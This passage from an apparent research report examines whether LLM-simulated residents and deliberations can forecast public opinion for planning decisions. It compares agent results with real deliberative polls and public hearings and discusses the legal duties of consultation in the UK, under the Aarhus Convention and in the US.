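| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

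Initial support among the agents ranged from 29 to 89%. After discussion, all six models had a majority for halting construction, although GPT-4.1-mini's was very small. Reading the summaries reduced support in five models, by up to 28 points, while the panel's support rose by about two. A government relying on any of these simulations would have expected the opposite of what the panel advised.

The closest simulated discussion missed the panel's final figure by 10 points, whereas a planner who assumed that the panel's opinion wouldn't change would have missed it by 2.2.

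Many undecided panel members made up their minds, but the balance between the two sides barely changed. The undecided share fell from 35.8% at the first survey to 3.3% by the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. When the agents could choose to be undecided, between 11% and 67% did so at the start, depending on the model, and between 0% and 27% did so after the discussion.

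The agents did better at identifying which groups were more supportive. Where two real groups differed by more than five points at the start, the agents put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. It may have helped that these profiles included the person's party, which the 640 personas had lacked. But the agents' support within each group was still wrong by 10 to 32 points on average.

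All six models named the real poll's outcome correctly when the researchers asked them directly, but this made little difference to their results. Renaming the plant and removing the date brought no model more than two points closer to the panel. Telling each agent its respondent's real first answer brought the final results closer, to between 43 and 54%, mostly because agents took the side they were given. The improvement therefore came from feeding the survey's own answers into the simulation.

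Jang and colleagues also tested how much weight agents give to what others say. They showed each agent an argument against its current view and changed only the label identifying who had made it. Of GPT-6-sol's agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own last speech, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, an argument persuaded fewer agents when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. Nobody ran this test on people, who might also discount a stranger's argument, but few people would switch sides as often as GPT-6-sol's agents did when told they had just argued for the other side.

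The comparison has limits, some of which put the agents at a disadvantage. The panel had weeks to study and three days together, with experts and moderators, while the agents had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and three short speeches. Five facts are a thin description of a person, and a group of six may behave differently from a larger one. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Jang and colleagues had no individual records from the later surveys, so they could compare only totals, and all their discussion tests concerned Korea. A fuller simulation might do better, but many planning simulations use profiles and briefings no richer than these and would need their own evidence.

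### Where other studies agree and disagree

Simulations of a second deliberative poll were similarly poor, but the models went wrong in different ways. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used data from America in One Room, which brought together 526 American voters in 2019. In the main test, agents received a balanced policy briefing but had no discussion, whereas the voters had both, so the comparison isn't exact. On questions about the opposing party, the voters became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1's agents became more hostile, by 0.50 points, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed. The other three models' agents became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the voters did.

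Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1's and Gemini 2.0 Flash's agents both became 0.75 points less hostile to the other party, more than three times the change in people who had spent days on politics. An irrelevant briefing is therefore a useful control, because it shows how much an agent's answers change when it has read nothing that should change them. Adding a discussion reduced the number of questions on which GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction from four of the five to one, but increased Gemini's exaggeration from 6.5 to 18 times the human change.

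Agent groups also tend to agree too much. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected discussions from 697 groups of four Americans on 107 topics, then built an agent for each participant from that person's demographic details, first opinion and reasons. The spread of private opinions within a group, measured by standard deviation, fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The agents appeared to respond too strongly to their partners' opinions, which seems to contradict Jang and colleagues. But Chuang and colleagues had no sealed monologue for comparison. An agent with an extreme view that drifts towards the middle by itself will usually also move towards its partner, so this drift could be mistaken for the partner's influence.

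In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) hid the agents from one another, with mixed results. Shao used agents to replay 100 real group discussions of a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started from one participant's answer. Among the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups in ordinary chat mode and 96% with reasoning switched on.

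In a version of the test with a fixed number of rounds, chat-mode groups agreed 87% of the time when agents could see one another's messages and 31% when they couldn't, so the agents clearly influenced one another. With reasoning on, agents agreed 91% of the time without seeing any messages, which suggests that most of their agreement came from solving the same puzzle separately. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning agents still almost always agreed, but 74% of the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

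These percentages may not apply to planning, because a zoning code, unlike a logic puzzle, has no right answer. Shao also tried the method on a classroom discussion of AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups, and there the agents were more stubborn than the students. The sample is tiny, but if the direction of the error can change with the topic, a city can't measure the error on one question and use it to correct the results on another.

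Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, found that discussion caused some agents to leave the side they started on, which partly contradicts Jang and colleagues. They gave ten agents firm views for or against subsidies for electric vehicles. In all five models tested without discussion, every agent stayed on its side for 20 rounds. With discussion, four in ten of Claude Opus 5's agents left their side, while GPT-4.1's agents remained in two camps.

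The designs differ in ways that may explain this. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' agents had firm personas and saw their own recent answers, much like the agents whose position Jang and colleagues restated. They also wrote no speeches when there was no discussion, and writing speeches seemed to move agents in the sealed monologues. In a separate test with a mix of views, Claude Opus 5's agents came close to agreement without discussion, and adding one made almost no difference. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) also found both effects, using factual and reasoning questions. Of the answers that changed after an agent saw its peers' answers, 55% also changed when the agent reconsidered alone, and 39% met a strict definition of conformity. So agents can influence one another, but how much depends on the model, the prompt and the question.

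### Richer grounding and training on real discussions

The most promising results come from models trained further on records of real discussions. Chuang and colleagues trained three small models on part of their data and tested them on groups and topics that the models hadn't seen. The standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.10 among the human participants, by 0.34 with the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.06 with the trained version. In one case, a participant who thought mainstream news was biased still thought so at the end. The untrained agent said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale, while the trained one kept its view. The trained models still made errors in predicting how individuals' opinions would change.

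Agents also did well when they replaced people at only one step. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used records of British groups of three to five people. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, a language model drafted a group statement, each person criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers trained agents to write the criticisms, giving each agent its participant's written opinion. Even when agents replaced the whole group at that step, the revised statement's estimated approval hardly fell. But the estimate came from another model, and the drafting model tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so the test was less likely to show when agents had missed one. A city could use the method only after residents had written their own opinions.

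Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, trained models on transcripts of an appeals court, a school board and a district council. The resulting agents sounded much more like the real speakers than untrained agents did, and human readers often couldn't tell simulated excerpts from real ones. A city could train agents the same way on recordings of its own meetings. However, the study didn't test whether the agents changed their opinions as the speakers would, and meeting recordings leave out residents who never attend.

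Modelling individuals more closely can also make agents too rigid. In one experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), agents modelled on particular people did not show the attitude change the researchers were looking for. A planning body that uses detailed models of individuals should therefore test whether the agents change their views too little, as well as too much.

### Why finding arguments remains open

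Jang and colleagues suggest that simulated discussions may be more useful for finding arguments than for predicting opinion, because their agents produced varied reasons on both sides. *Too Open for Opinion* (2025) likewise presents simulated debates as a cheap way to explore arguments before talking to real participants. The 29-point gap and the wrong majority on Shin-Kori do not rule out this use.

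But nobody has shown that it works, either. Jang and colleagues had records of people's opinions but not their arguments, so they couldn't check whether people would give the agents' reasons. Even a long list of reasons might leave out the one that matters most to a neighbourhood. *Beyond the Townhall* accepts that a simulated audience can suggest likely questions, such as those about cost and timeline, but planning staff would usually think of those themselves.

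Agents also seem to be weak at bringing out unusual information. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared human group chats about logic puzzles with matched agent discussions. The agents followed the majority more often, reached agreement earlier and brought out less unique information. In a planning discussion, a resident who knows that a street has no sidewalk is likely to be the only one in the group who does. If agents drop such points early, a city might find more objections by questioning each agent separately.

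### A test to run before relying on a result

A planning body that wants to use a simulated discussion as a forecast can first test it against a real one. The procedure below combines Jang and colleagues' controls with recommendations from Wali and Tayyab and from Shao.

1. **Fix the claim.** Staff write down what the simulation should predict and how large an error they can accept, for example support for a draft to within five points. They also settle the prompts, models and scoring before they see any human results.
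2. **Hold a real discussion.** The city recruits a random sample of residents, surveys them, gives them balanced materials, lets them discuss the draft and surveys them again. With 100 people, a percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. With 471, as in the Shin-Kori panel, it is about 4.5.
3. **Compare starting opinions.** Staff check the totals, the differences between groups, the variety within each group and the share of undecided people. If the agents fail here, what they say to one another can't rescue the forecast.
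4. **Remove the discussion.** The same agents go through a sealed monologue twice, answer the survey again without speaking, and read a briefing on an irrelevant subject. If they change about as much as they did in the full discussion, the change isn't evidence of mutual influence.
5. **Vary the set-up.** Staff run the discussion on models from at least three companies, with and without a restated position, and with rooms that start out unanimous on either side. A forecast that depends on these choices isn't a forecast about residents.
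6. **Compare the changes.** The simulation should come closer to the residents' final opinions than the simple assumption that nobody changes their mind. Staff should count silent participants and undecided answers in the same way for people and agents.

Simulating 83 rooms on three models, twice as discussions and twice as monologues, would cost less than $1,000 at the prices used earlier. The real discussion costs far more, so the test is worth the money only if the simulation then works for later drafts, and Shao's results suggest that success on one topic may not carry over to another. A national planning ministry, or a group of cities with similar zoning disputes, could justify the expense more easily than a single council.

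Testing whether a simulation finds useful objections is much cheaper, because a city can use an old consultation. Lakewood's staff could give agents the 2025 draft code and list their objections, preferably using a model trained before residents commented on the draft. Reviewers who don't know where each objection came from could match the list against the residents' real comments. They would count the real objections the agents found, the real objections they missed, and the agents' objections that were wrong. Staff should also write their own list beforehand and ask the same model for objections in a single prompt, without any personas. If the single prompt does as well, the city doesn't need a simulated discussion to find objections.

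## Representativeness: simulated stakeholders and the people who take part

An inaccurate simulation of residents might still be a better guide to their opinions than a public hearing, because the people who speak at hearings aren't typical either. To compare the two, a planning body needs to know how far each differs from the population.

### Who speaks at planning meetings

Massachusetts requires detailed minutes of public meetings, and most towns around Boston record the name and address of everyone who speaks. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Glick and Palmer, 2019) used the minutes to study 3,123 people who had commented on housing proposals in 97 cities and towns between 2015 and 2017. The researchers matched 83% of them to the voter register. The commenters' average age was 59, compared with 51 for other registered voters, and they had been registered at the same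 address for about 17 years, compared with 12. Women made up 43% of the commenters and 51% of other voters. In Arlington, where the researchers checked property records, renters made up 39% of the town but 22% of the speakers.

The gap in opinion was larger. Of the comments, 15% supported the proposed housing and 63% opposed it. In a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same places chose to keep a state law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. Attendance may not explain all of this gap, since a person can support such a law and still object to a building next door. The state also requires boards to notify nearby property owners, so a hearing on a single building is partly meant for the neighbours.

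The commenters' age and sex didn't predict whether they opposed new housing, so weighting their comments to match each town's mix of ages and sexes would have left most of the opposition in place. The commenters probably differed from their neighbours mainly in having a reason to attend, which census data don't record. Planners also can't assume that hearings always lean against new housing, because most speakers at Lakewood's first hearing favoured the code that voters later repealed.

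Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, found a similar pattern in California. They transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 cities and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records. About one registered voter in 1,000 speaks each year, which in Lakewood would be fewer than 120 people. Speakers were on average four years older than other registered voters, and 62% were white and non-Hispanic, compared with 46% of other registered voters. The gap in home ownership was smaller, with 74% of speakers owning homes compared with 70% of the others. The matching worked less well for names of African origin, which may exaggerate the racial gap slightly. The comparison also leaves out everyone who isn't registered to vote.

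Making meetings easier to attend doesn't seem to change the mix of speakers much. During the pandemic, most of these councils let residents speak by video or phone, and many ended this later, at different times. When a city ended remote access, fewer people spoke, but Martin and Venugopal found no clear change in who spoke, apart from some effect on age.

Selection by lot reduces the skew more directly. Organisers typically invite a random set of households, then draw a group from those who accept so that it resembles the population in age, sex and other respects. They can also ask people's views on the issue on the reply form and balance the group by opinion, which would help with the problem in the Boston data. People can still refuse, so some self-selection remains.

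Filling the places on a citizens' panel takes time and money. The Shin-Kori commission interviewed about 40 people by phone for each place on its panel, and Climate Assembly UK's budget came to about £4,800 per member. A panel of about 100 people would also include only about two from a community that makes up 2% of the population.

### Where simulated answers come close

Language models have done well at predicting which of several messages will have more effect. A 2026 study in *Nature* led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, described by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, covered 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents along with each experiment's messages and questions, then compared the simulated differences between messages with the real ones. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and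 colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, so memorised results can't explain the success.

This is encouraging for a council that only wants to compare drafts. But GPT-4's estimates of the effects were about twice their real size. If agents' support rises by 12 points when staff add a parking requirement, residents' support might rise by six. The experiments also tested short texts on national samples, whereas a zoning draft is longer and depends more on local conditions.

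The models do less well when an effect depends on who is responding. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues that used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. The model recovered 76% of main effects, which are differences across the whole sample, but only 47% of interactions, where the effect depends on something else, such as the person's group. *Simulating Public Opinion* cites a test on published field experiments in which GPT-4 was right about 78% of the time but did worse on studies that were about gender or set outside the West. If a parking requirement pleased homeowners and annoyed renters, the council would need to know about that interaction.

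Predicting how many people hold an opinion is also harder than ranking messages. The polling company Gallup is testing agents made by Simile, whose founders include Stanford researchers. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, by Marlar and Ritter, describes how each agent was built from an in-depth interview with one of about 1,000 members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel. Early national results were "close enough" for Gallup to continue, especially on questions related to the interview topics. Marlar and Ritter give no error figures, and Gallup has yet to test how well the agents reproduce differences between groups. It also plans to measure how quickly the predictions go out of date, and it will not use simulated responses for its published estimates of public opinion.

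Simile's method builds on a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park. According to the overview *AI-generated survey data*, his agents, modelled on 1,052 people, matched those people's answers 85% as well as the people themselves did when asked again later (a normalised accuracy of 0.85). Gupta (2026), however, in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a newer study that found that digital twins (agents modelled on particular people) don't yet reproduce those people's views.

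Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that the company's first test came within about four points of national opinion on frequently asked political questions. The average error for subgroups was 10 points, and it could reach 30 for the smallest ones. According to *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the agents did much worse on less familiar questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in these results, but they agree with Smith's findings for the Pew Research Center. A new local zoning proposal is less familiar than almost anything in a national poll.

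### How an accurate average can hide wrong groups

Suppose 60% of a city's renters and 45% of its homeowners support duplexes, and each group makes up half the city. Overall support is 52.5%. A model that gives every agent the most likely answer for its group will have all the renters say yes and all the homeowners say no. The simulated total is 50%, close to the real 52.5%, but the simulation overstates support among renters by 40 points and understates it among homeowners by 45. If two-thirds of voters are homeowners, real support among voters will be 50%, but the simulation will put it at 33%.

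Real models make milder versions of this error. The overview *Synthetic respondents* cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues on questions about abortion and immigration. Language models put almost all the probability on the most common answer in 80 to 100% of subgroups, while opinion in a large American election survey was that lopsided in only 30 to 40% of subgroups. Smith also reports that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. In a simulated hearing, renters would seem united against homeowners, and a renter who dislikes duplexes or a homeowner who wants one might not appear.

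Simulated respondents can match a population's overall opinions and still get wrong how those opinions vary with people's characteristics. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of ChatGPT, and about 48% of the estimated relationships were wrong, according to *AI-generated survey data*. Newer models may have improved, but the Korean agents in Jang and colleagues' study were still no better than chance at identifying which group favoured a position more.

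A city can't easily know in advance which groups a model will get wrong. The *Nature* study by Ashokkumar's team found broadly similar accuracy across groups, with some differences in favour of white and Republican samples. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found digital twins especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults. Both results could be right, because the *Nature* study predicted the effects of messages and Smith's estimated opinions.

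The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, is developing a test for this problem called the Digital Twin Evaluation Framework. According to eWEEK, a model receives a group's demographic details and its answers to earlier questions, then has to predict what share of the group will choose each answer to a new question. If 45% of renters support a plan, 35% oppose it and 20% are unsure, a model that predicts 95% support scores badly even though it gets the most common answer right. The framework doesn't set a minimum accuracy that a model must reach before a public body can use it.

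Most of these tests used national samples, so they don't show how accurate the agents are for a single neighbourhood. Checking this is expensive because a city survey of 400 people would include only about 20 from an area with 5% of the residents, too few to show whether the agents for that area represented them accurately.

### What an error is worth in respondents

One way to judge a simulation's error is to ask how many randomly chosen residents would give an equally good estimate. If half of a city supports a plan and staff ask *n* residents at random, the share of supporters in the sample has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. The average distance from the true figure is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the average error *e* and the equivalent sample size are

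$$e\approx\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}},\qquad n\approx\frac{0.16}{e^2}$$

| Average error | Equivalent random sample | Simulation with an error of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 31 points | 2 people | Jang and colleagues' agents with full life stories |
| 10 points | 16 people | Verasight, average for subgroups |
| 4 points | 100 people | Verasight, familiar national questions |
| 3 points | 180 people | Qi and colleagues' estimate of Biden's share in 2020 |

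Jang and colleagues' figure is an average over groups. The agents playing people over 60, for example, would be about as accurate as a random sample of two real people over 60. The formula is rough for samples this small, since the actual average error of two random respondents is 25 points. It also assumes a nearly even split. If 90% of residents support a plan, random samples vary less, and a three-point error is what a sample of only about 64 people would give.

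The formula doesn't fully hold for real surveys either, because many people don't answer. But staff can estimate a random sample's likely error before seeing the result, whereas they can learn a simulation's error only by comparing it with real answers. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* calls synthetic samples "predictions, not measurements" for a similar reason.

Adding agents hardly reduces an error that they all share. Suppose that half of residents support a plan but every agent has a 60% chance of doing so. The typical error (the root mean square) of *N* agents is then

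$$\sqrt{0.10^2+\frac{0.24}{N}}$$

The typical error is about 11 points for 100 agents and still 10 points for 10,000. For random samples of residents of the same sizes, it would fall from 5 points to half a point.

Simulated results can also be consistent without being accurate. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on a research network's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), describes a test by Jahn and colleagues. They generated 21 datasets about plant-based meat with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and gave the same survey to people in three weekly waves. The simulated results came to match one another closely, but they did not match the human answers as closely.

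Using several models helps only if their errors differ. Some of the six models' first estimates for the Shin-Kori panel were too high and others too low, so their average, 55%, was only two points below the panel's result. After the discussion, all six estimates were too low, and their average was 18 points below the result.

A small survey of real people can correct an error that the agents share. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) discusses ways to combine model predictions with human answers in experiments, and the basic idea also works for surveys. Staff have agents predict how a large sample of residents would answer a question, then ask a random few hundred of those residents the same question. For each person surveyed, they subtract the prediction from the real answer. They then add the average of these differences to the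 average prediction for the whole sample.

With well-chosen weights and a large enough set of predictions, a survey of *n* people can be as precise as a survey of *n*/(1 − *r*²) people, where *r* is the correlation between each person's answer and the prediction for that person. If *r* is 0.5, 300 respondents would give the precision of 400. If *r* is 0.2, they would give the precision of only about 313, which may be too small a gain to justify building the agents.

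Hearings also do badly by this measure. Among the Boston comments that took a side, 19% supported the housing, 37 percentage points below the referendum result. If all of that gap came from who attended, the comments of more than 3,000 people would be about as accurate a poll as asking one resident chosen at random. The comments may be more representative than that, since the referendum asked a different question, but a council could not use these hearings or the weaker simulations to estimate what share of the town supports a plan.

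The two errors may also overlap. People who write a lot online are overrepresented in the text that models learn from, and eWEEK warns that digital twins may amplify those who are already visible there. If older homeowners in a city also write most of the posts about zoning, adding agents to a hearing could repeat the hearing's bias toward them. Staff can see who came to a hearing and compare them with the voter register. A model's bias is harder to see because the personas' descriptions can match the census even when their opinions differ from those of the people they represent.

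### AGORA: the same plan with different people at the meeting

A transit agency can't repeat a hearing with a different audience to see how much the plan depends on who came. In *AGORA*, Jung-Hoon Cho and Cathy Wu of MIT tried this with agents, creating 64 personas and choosing eight for each meeting according to one of eight attendance profiles. One profile was representative, and each of the others gave extra weight to a different group: affluent older people, car owners, retired homeowners, downtown professionals, people who depend on transit, low-income and disabled people, or regulars from advocacy groups and planning bodies.

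A planning agent proposed a set of 12 routes, and a program calculated the costs to passengers and the operator. The eight agents then criticised the plan and voted on it on a scale from 0 to 1, and the planning agent revised it. This continued for up to eight rounds. In half of these runs, a plan had to pass three thresholds: an average vote of at least 0.55, no more than 20% of travel demand unserved, and limited differences in service between groups. Cho and Wu repeated each combination ten times on two standard test networks, one with 15 nodes (stops or areas) and one with 30.

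Who attended made no statistically significant difference on either network. On the smaller network, between 90 and 100% of runs for each profile produced an acceptable plan, and the thresholds made the plans more alike across profiles. On the larger network, only 20 to 50% did, mostly because the plans left too much demand unserved, and the thresholds did not make the plans more alike. Cho and Wu conclude that planners have to set the thresholds separately for each network.

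Who attends may still matter at real hearings, even though the study found no significant effect. With ten runs per profile, it could easily have missed a modest effect. The meetings also differed less than their names suggest. Matching the income mix of the full set of personas would have meant replacing just over one of the eight people in the representative meetings and between three and four in the most skewed ones.

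Flattening could also explain the result. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and if a simulated car owner and a simulated bus rider judge routes in much the same way, swapping them won't change the plan. The researchers could test this by removing the route a persona relies on and checking whether its vote falls.

Cho and Wu also argue that attendance affects the plan through discussion, because without discussion every profile produced the same plan. But in that control condition, a program only picked a finished design from a fixed catalogue, which held 11 designs for the smaller network. The meeting's preferences could affect which design was picked, but the design couldn't be changed afterwards. When the agents did discuss the plan, the profiles didn't differ significantly, so the variation that appeared may be due to chance differences between runs. A better control would let the planning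 agent revise the routes the same number of times without any criticism, or with criticism from a different meeting. Cho and Wu acknowledge that their comparison measures the combined effect of criticism, revision and the search for new routes.

The benefit of the discussions also depended on the network. On the smaller network, an ordinary optimisation program without discussion beat every profile's median plan on passenger cost, operator cost and the share of trips without a transfer. On the larger one, the same program left half of demand unserved, while the plans made after discussion left roughly a fifth to a third unserved.

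Cho and Wu recommend "representative synthetic populations" as a safeguard when an agency can't get balanced attendance, but the evidence for this is thin. Representative meetings did best on some measures of fairness and worst-case cost on the smaller network, but the overall link between skewed meetings and unequal costs wasn't statistically significant. On the larger network, with thresholds, representative meetings left 24% of demand unserved, compared with 20% for meetings weighted towards car owners.

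The advice also depends on the personas representing real people. Cho and Wu built them from templates with assigned preferences, so a representative simulated meeting reflects only those templates. Cho and Wu plan to calibrate the system against records of real participation. Figures like Martin and Venugopal's could help an agency make the attendance profiles more realistic, but the agency would still need to survey riders to find out what they want.

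### Knowledge that comes with the residents

Almost 15% of the comments against new housing at the meetings Einstein and colleagues studied mentioned flooding, and many named a specific basement, yard or street. At one meeting, a woman from Newburyport said that Boyd Drive already flooded and that nobody had assessed how new building would affect existing homes. In Reading, a man described water problems at a couple of homes on Dustin Road and doubted that the proposed rain gardens would work.

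A simulation could include renters, homeowners and commuters in the right proportions and still lack information about Dustin Road. A city can give its agents flood maps and complaint records, but the records omit wet basements that residents never reported. Bickley also points out that simulated respondents have no real stake in the issue. A homeowner whose basement floods has a reason to keep asking about drainage after the planner has given a reassuring answer.

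Hearings also miss local knowledge because not everyone is equally able to provide it. One man in Foxborough commissioned his own traffic study, which typically costs thousands of dollars. A street of renters might have worse traffic but nobody who can afford a study or is free to attend a hearing. Simulating those renters would include them in the deliberation without supplying what they know. Marlar and Ritter see potential in modelling hard-to-reach populations, but these groups have often given the fewest real answers that could be used to build or check an agent.

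A city can use its attendance records to find out whose knowledge it is missing. If it writes down speakers' addresses, as most towns around Boston do, staff can map them, see which affected streets no speaker came from, and knock on doors there before they revise the draft.

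## Accountability: the duty to consult and the record of a simulation

A resident who reports a wet basement at a hearing gives planners a fact that the law in many places requires them to consider. If they ignore her, she can complain and sometimes go to court, but a persona agent can't do either. A planning body that runs a simulation still has the same legal duties to real residents. It also needs a record that lets outsiders find mistakes, since no agent will report them.

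### The options Haringey left out

In 2012 the British government was abolishing a benefit that helped poorer households pay council tax, the local property tax. Each English council had to design a replacement with about 10% less government money and consult people on its draft. Haringey, a London borough, proposed to cut working-age claimants' relief by about 20%. It delivered a booklet and questionnaire to 36,000 households and got 1,251 questionnaires back. The booklet presented the cut as the unavoidable result of lower funding. It didn't mention that the council could raise council tax, cut services or use its reserves, although 58% of English councils ended up covering at least part of the gap in such ways.

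In the UK Supreme Court's *R (Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), the judges held that this consultation was unlawful. They also endorsed four requirements known as the Gunning criteria, after a 1985 case about school closures:

1. The public body consults while its proposal is still at a formative stage.
2. It gives enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond.
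3. It gives them adequate time to do so.
4. It conscientiously takes the results into account before it decides.

The judges reached the same result for different reasons. Lord Wilson relied on fairness, holding that consultation brings the decision-maker relevant information and tests it, spares people a sense of injustice, and reflects a democratic principle. Lord Reed relied on the statute, whose purpose he took to be public participation in the council's decision. Two other judges agreed with both of them, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary. A good simulation might serve the first of Lord Wilson's purposes by providing information, but it would not serve the purpose Lord Reed identified, because the public does not participate in it.

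Lord Reed added that the common law imposes no general duty to consult everyone a measure may affect. The duty comes from a statute, a promise, an established practice or an interest strong enough to justify expecting consultation. Where none of these applies, a council could run a simulation and consult nobody without breaching the law on consultation.

The judgment matters most to a council that uses a simulation to narrow its options. Suppose staff show agents four drafts and drop three. Residents who see only the fourth are in much the same position as Haringey's claimants. A council may put forward the option it prefers, but depending on the statute and the context, it may have to outline the realistic alternatives and say why it rejected them. If it rejected them because of the agents' responses, residents should be able to dispute that reason.

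### Environmental decisions and American federal rules

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental decisions that the UK ratified in 2005, defines the public as "natural or legal persons" and their associations (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making*, 2005). A persona agent is neither a human being nor a legal person, which is an organisation such as a company, so it is hard to see how its speeches could count as public participation under the treaty.

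For listed projects such as refineries and power stations, authorities must let the public take part early, "when all options are open", and allow reasonable time. They must take due account of the outcome and publish their decision with reasons. The duties to allow early participation and reasonable time, and to take due account of the outcome, also apply to environmental plans and programmes. Anyone can ask for environmental information, which includes information on plans that affect land or landscape. A simulation of how residents would react to such a plan arguably counts as environmental information. An authority may be able to withhold unfinished material, internal communications or a supplier's commercial secrets, but it must weigh the public interest in disclosure.

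US federal agencies follow a procedure called notice and comment when they make rules. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* requires an agency to publish its proposal and let "interested persons" submit written data, views or arguments. The agency must then consider the relevant matter they present, according to the same provision in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021). It can skip the procedure if it finds good cause to think it impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but it must publish its reasons. Having simulated the comments would be a weak reason to call real ones unnecessary, since a simulation can't show that real people have nothing to add. The act doesn't cover city councils, so Lakewood's hearings depend on Colorado law and the city's own rules.

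### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Developers of Britain's largest projects, such as power stations, reservoirs and major roads, no longer have to consult affected people and public bodies before they apply for permission. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 ended that duty, and government guidance on good practice takes its place, according to the UK government's *Streamlining infrastructure planning* (2026). The change took effect on 24 July 2026 (law firm BCLP, *The end of statutory pre-application consultation and other DCO regime changes*, 2026). Developers must still publicise their proposals (law firm TLT, *Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025*), and an examination still follows the application.

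In Parallel Parliament's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects Regime* (2025), the minister argued for the reform mostly on the grounds of delay. The average time to win consent rose from 2.6 years in 2012 to 4.2 in 2021. The government also thinks that developers avoided improving their schemes because they feared having to consult again. Under the reform, a developer could now test a proposed reservoir on simulated villagers before applying, without asking the real ones, and not breach any statutory duty to consult at that stage.

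Without a duty to consult, people who object to a poor consultation also lose a legal standard to appeal to. In June 2026 Calderdale Council told the developers of a proposed wind farm to scrap their statutory consultation because of serious flaws (Eichler, 2026, *Council demands wind farm developer restart consultation over errors*). That complaint would carry less weight against a developer with no duty to consult.

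The reform doesn't affect ordinary local consultations, where the Gunning criteria still apply. According to The Consultation Institute, a British organisation that advises public bodies, England's new Consultation Direction, in force since 2026, covers when planning authorities must consult the Secretary of State before refusing an application.

### Applying the rules to a simulation

No court appears to have ruled on the use of simulated stakeholders in a public consultation. The requirements above are settled law, but how they apply to a simulation is an inference that a court could reject.

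A simulated comment almost certainly doesn't count as a consultation response. The nearest precedent is a British consultation on vaping in October 2023, which drew 118,756 responses. The health department attributed 76% of these to bots and excluded them. The Swansea councillor Peter Black (2026) recounts this in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, citing press coverage of a University of Edinburgh study. Of the valid responses, 79.6% supported the government's plans. If the department had counted the bots, and nearly all of them opposed the plans, measured support would have been about 19%. Those bots posed as people, whereas a council would label its agents, but counting labelled agents would distort the result in the same way.

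A resident or developer could still attach a simulation to their comment as evidence. It would count as part of one person's response, however many agents it contained, and that person could be asked to defend it.

A simulation also doesn't seem to justify a shorter comment period. People need time to hear about a proposal, read it and prepare a reply, and they need just as long when agents have discussed it first. Where a statute sets a minimum period, the council cannot shorten it below that. The council can instead save time after the period closes, by using AI to sort the real comments. In the first trial of a tool that does this for local plans, analysis time fell from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to MHCLG.

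It is less clear whether a simulation could help show that a council kept an open mind. The Consultation Institute explains that councillors are free to favour an outcome, but can't safely treat consultation as a formality once they have in effect decided. Drafts that changed after simulated objections are some evidence that the proposal was still formative, but they can't show that councillors considered what residents said, because residents hadn't commented yet. The simulation record might also help a claimant. If staff wrote in a memo before the comment period that they had dealt with all likely objections, the memo would look like evidence of a closed mind.

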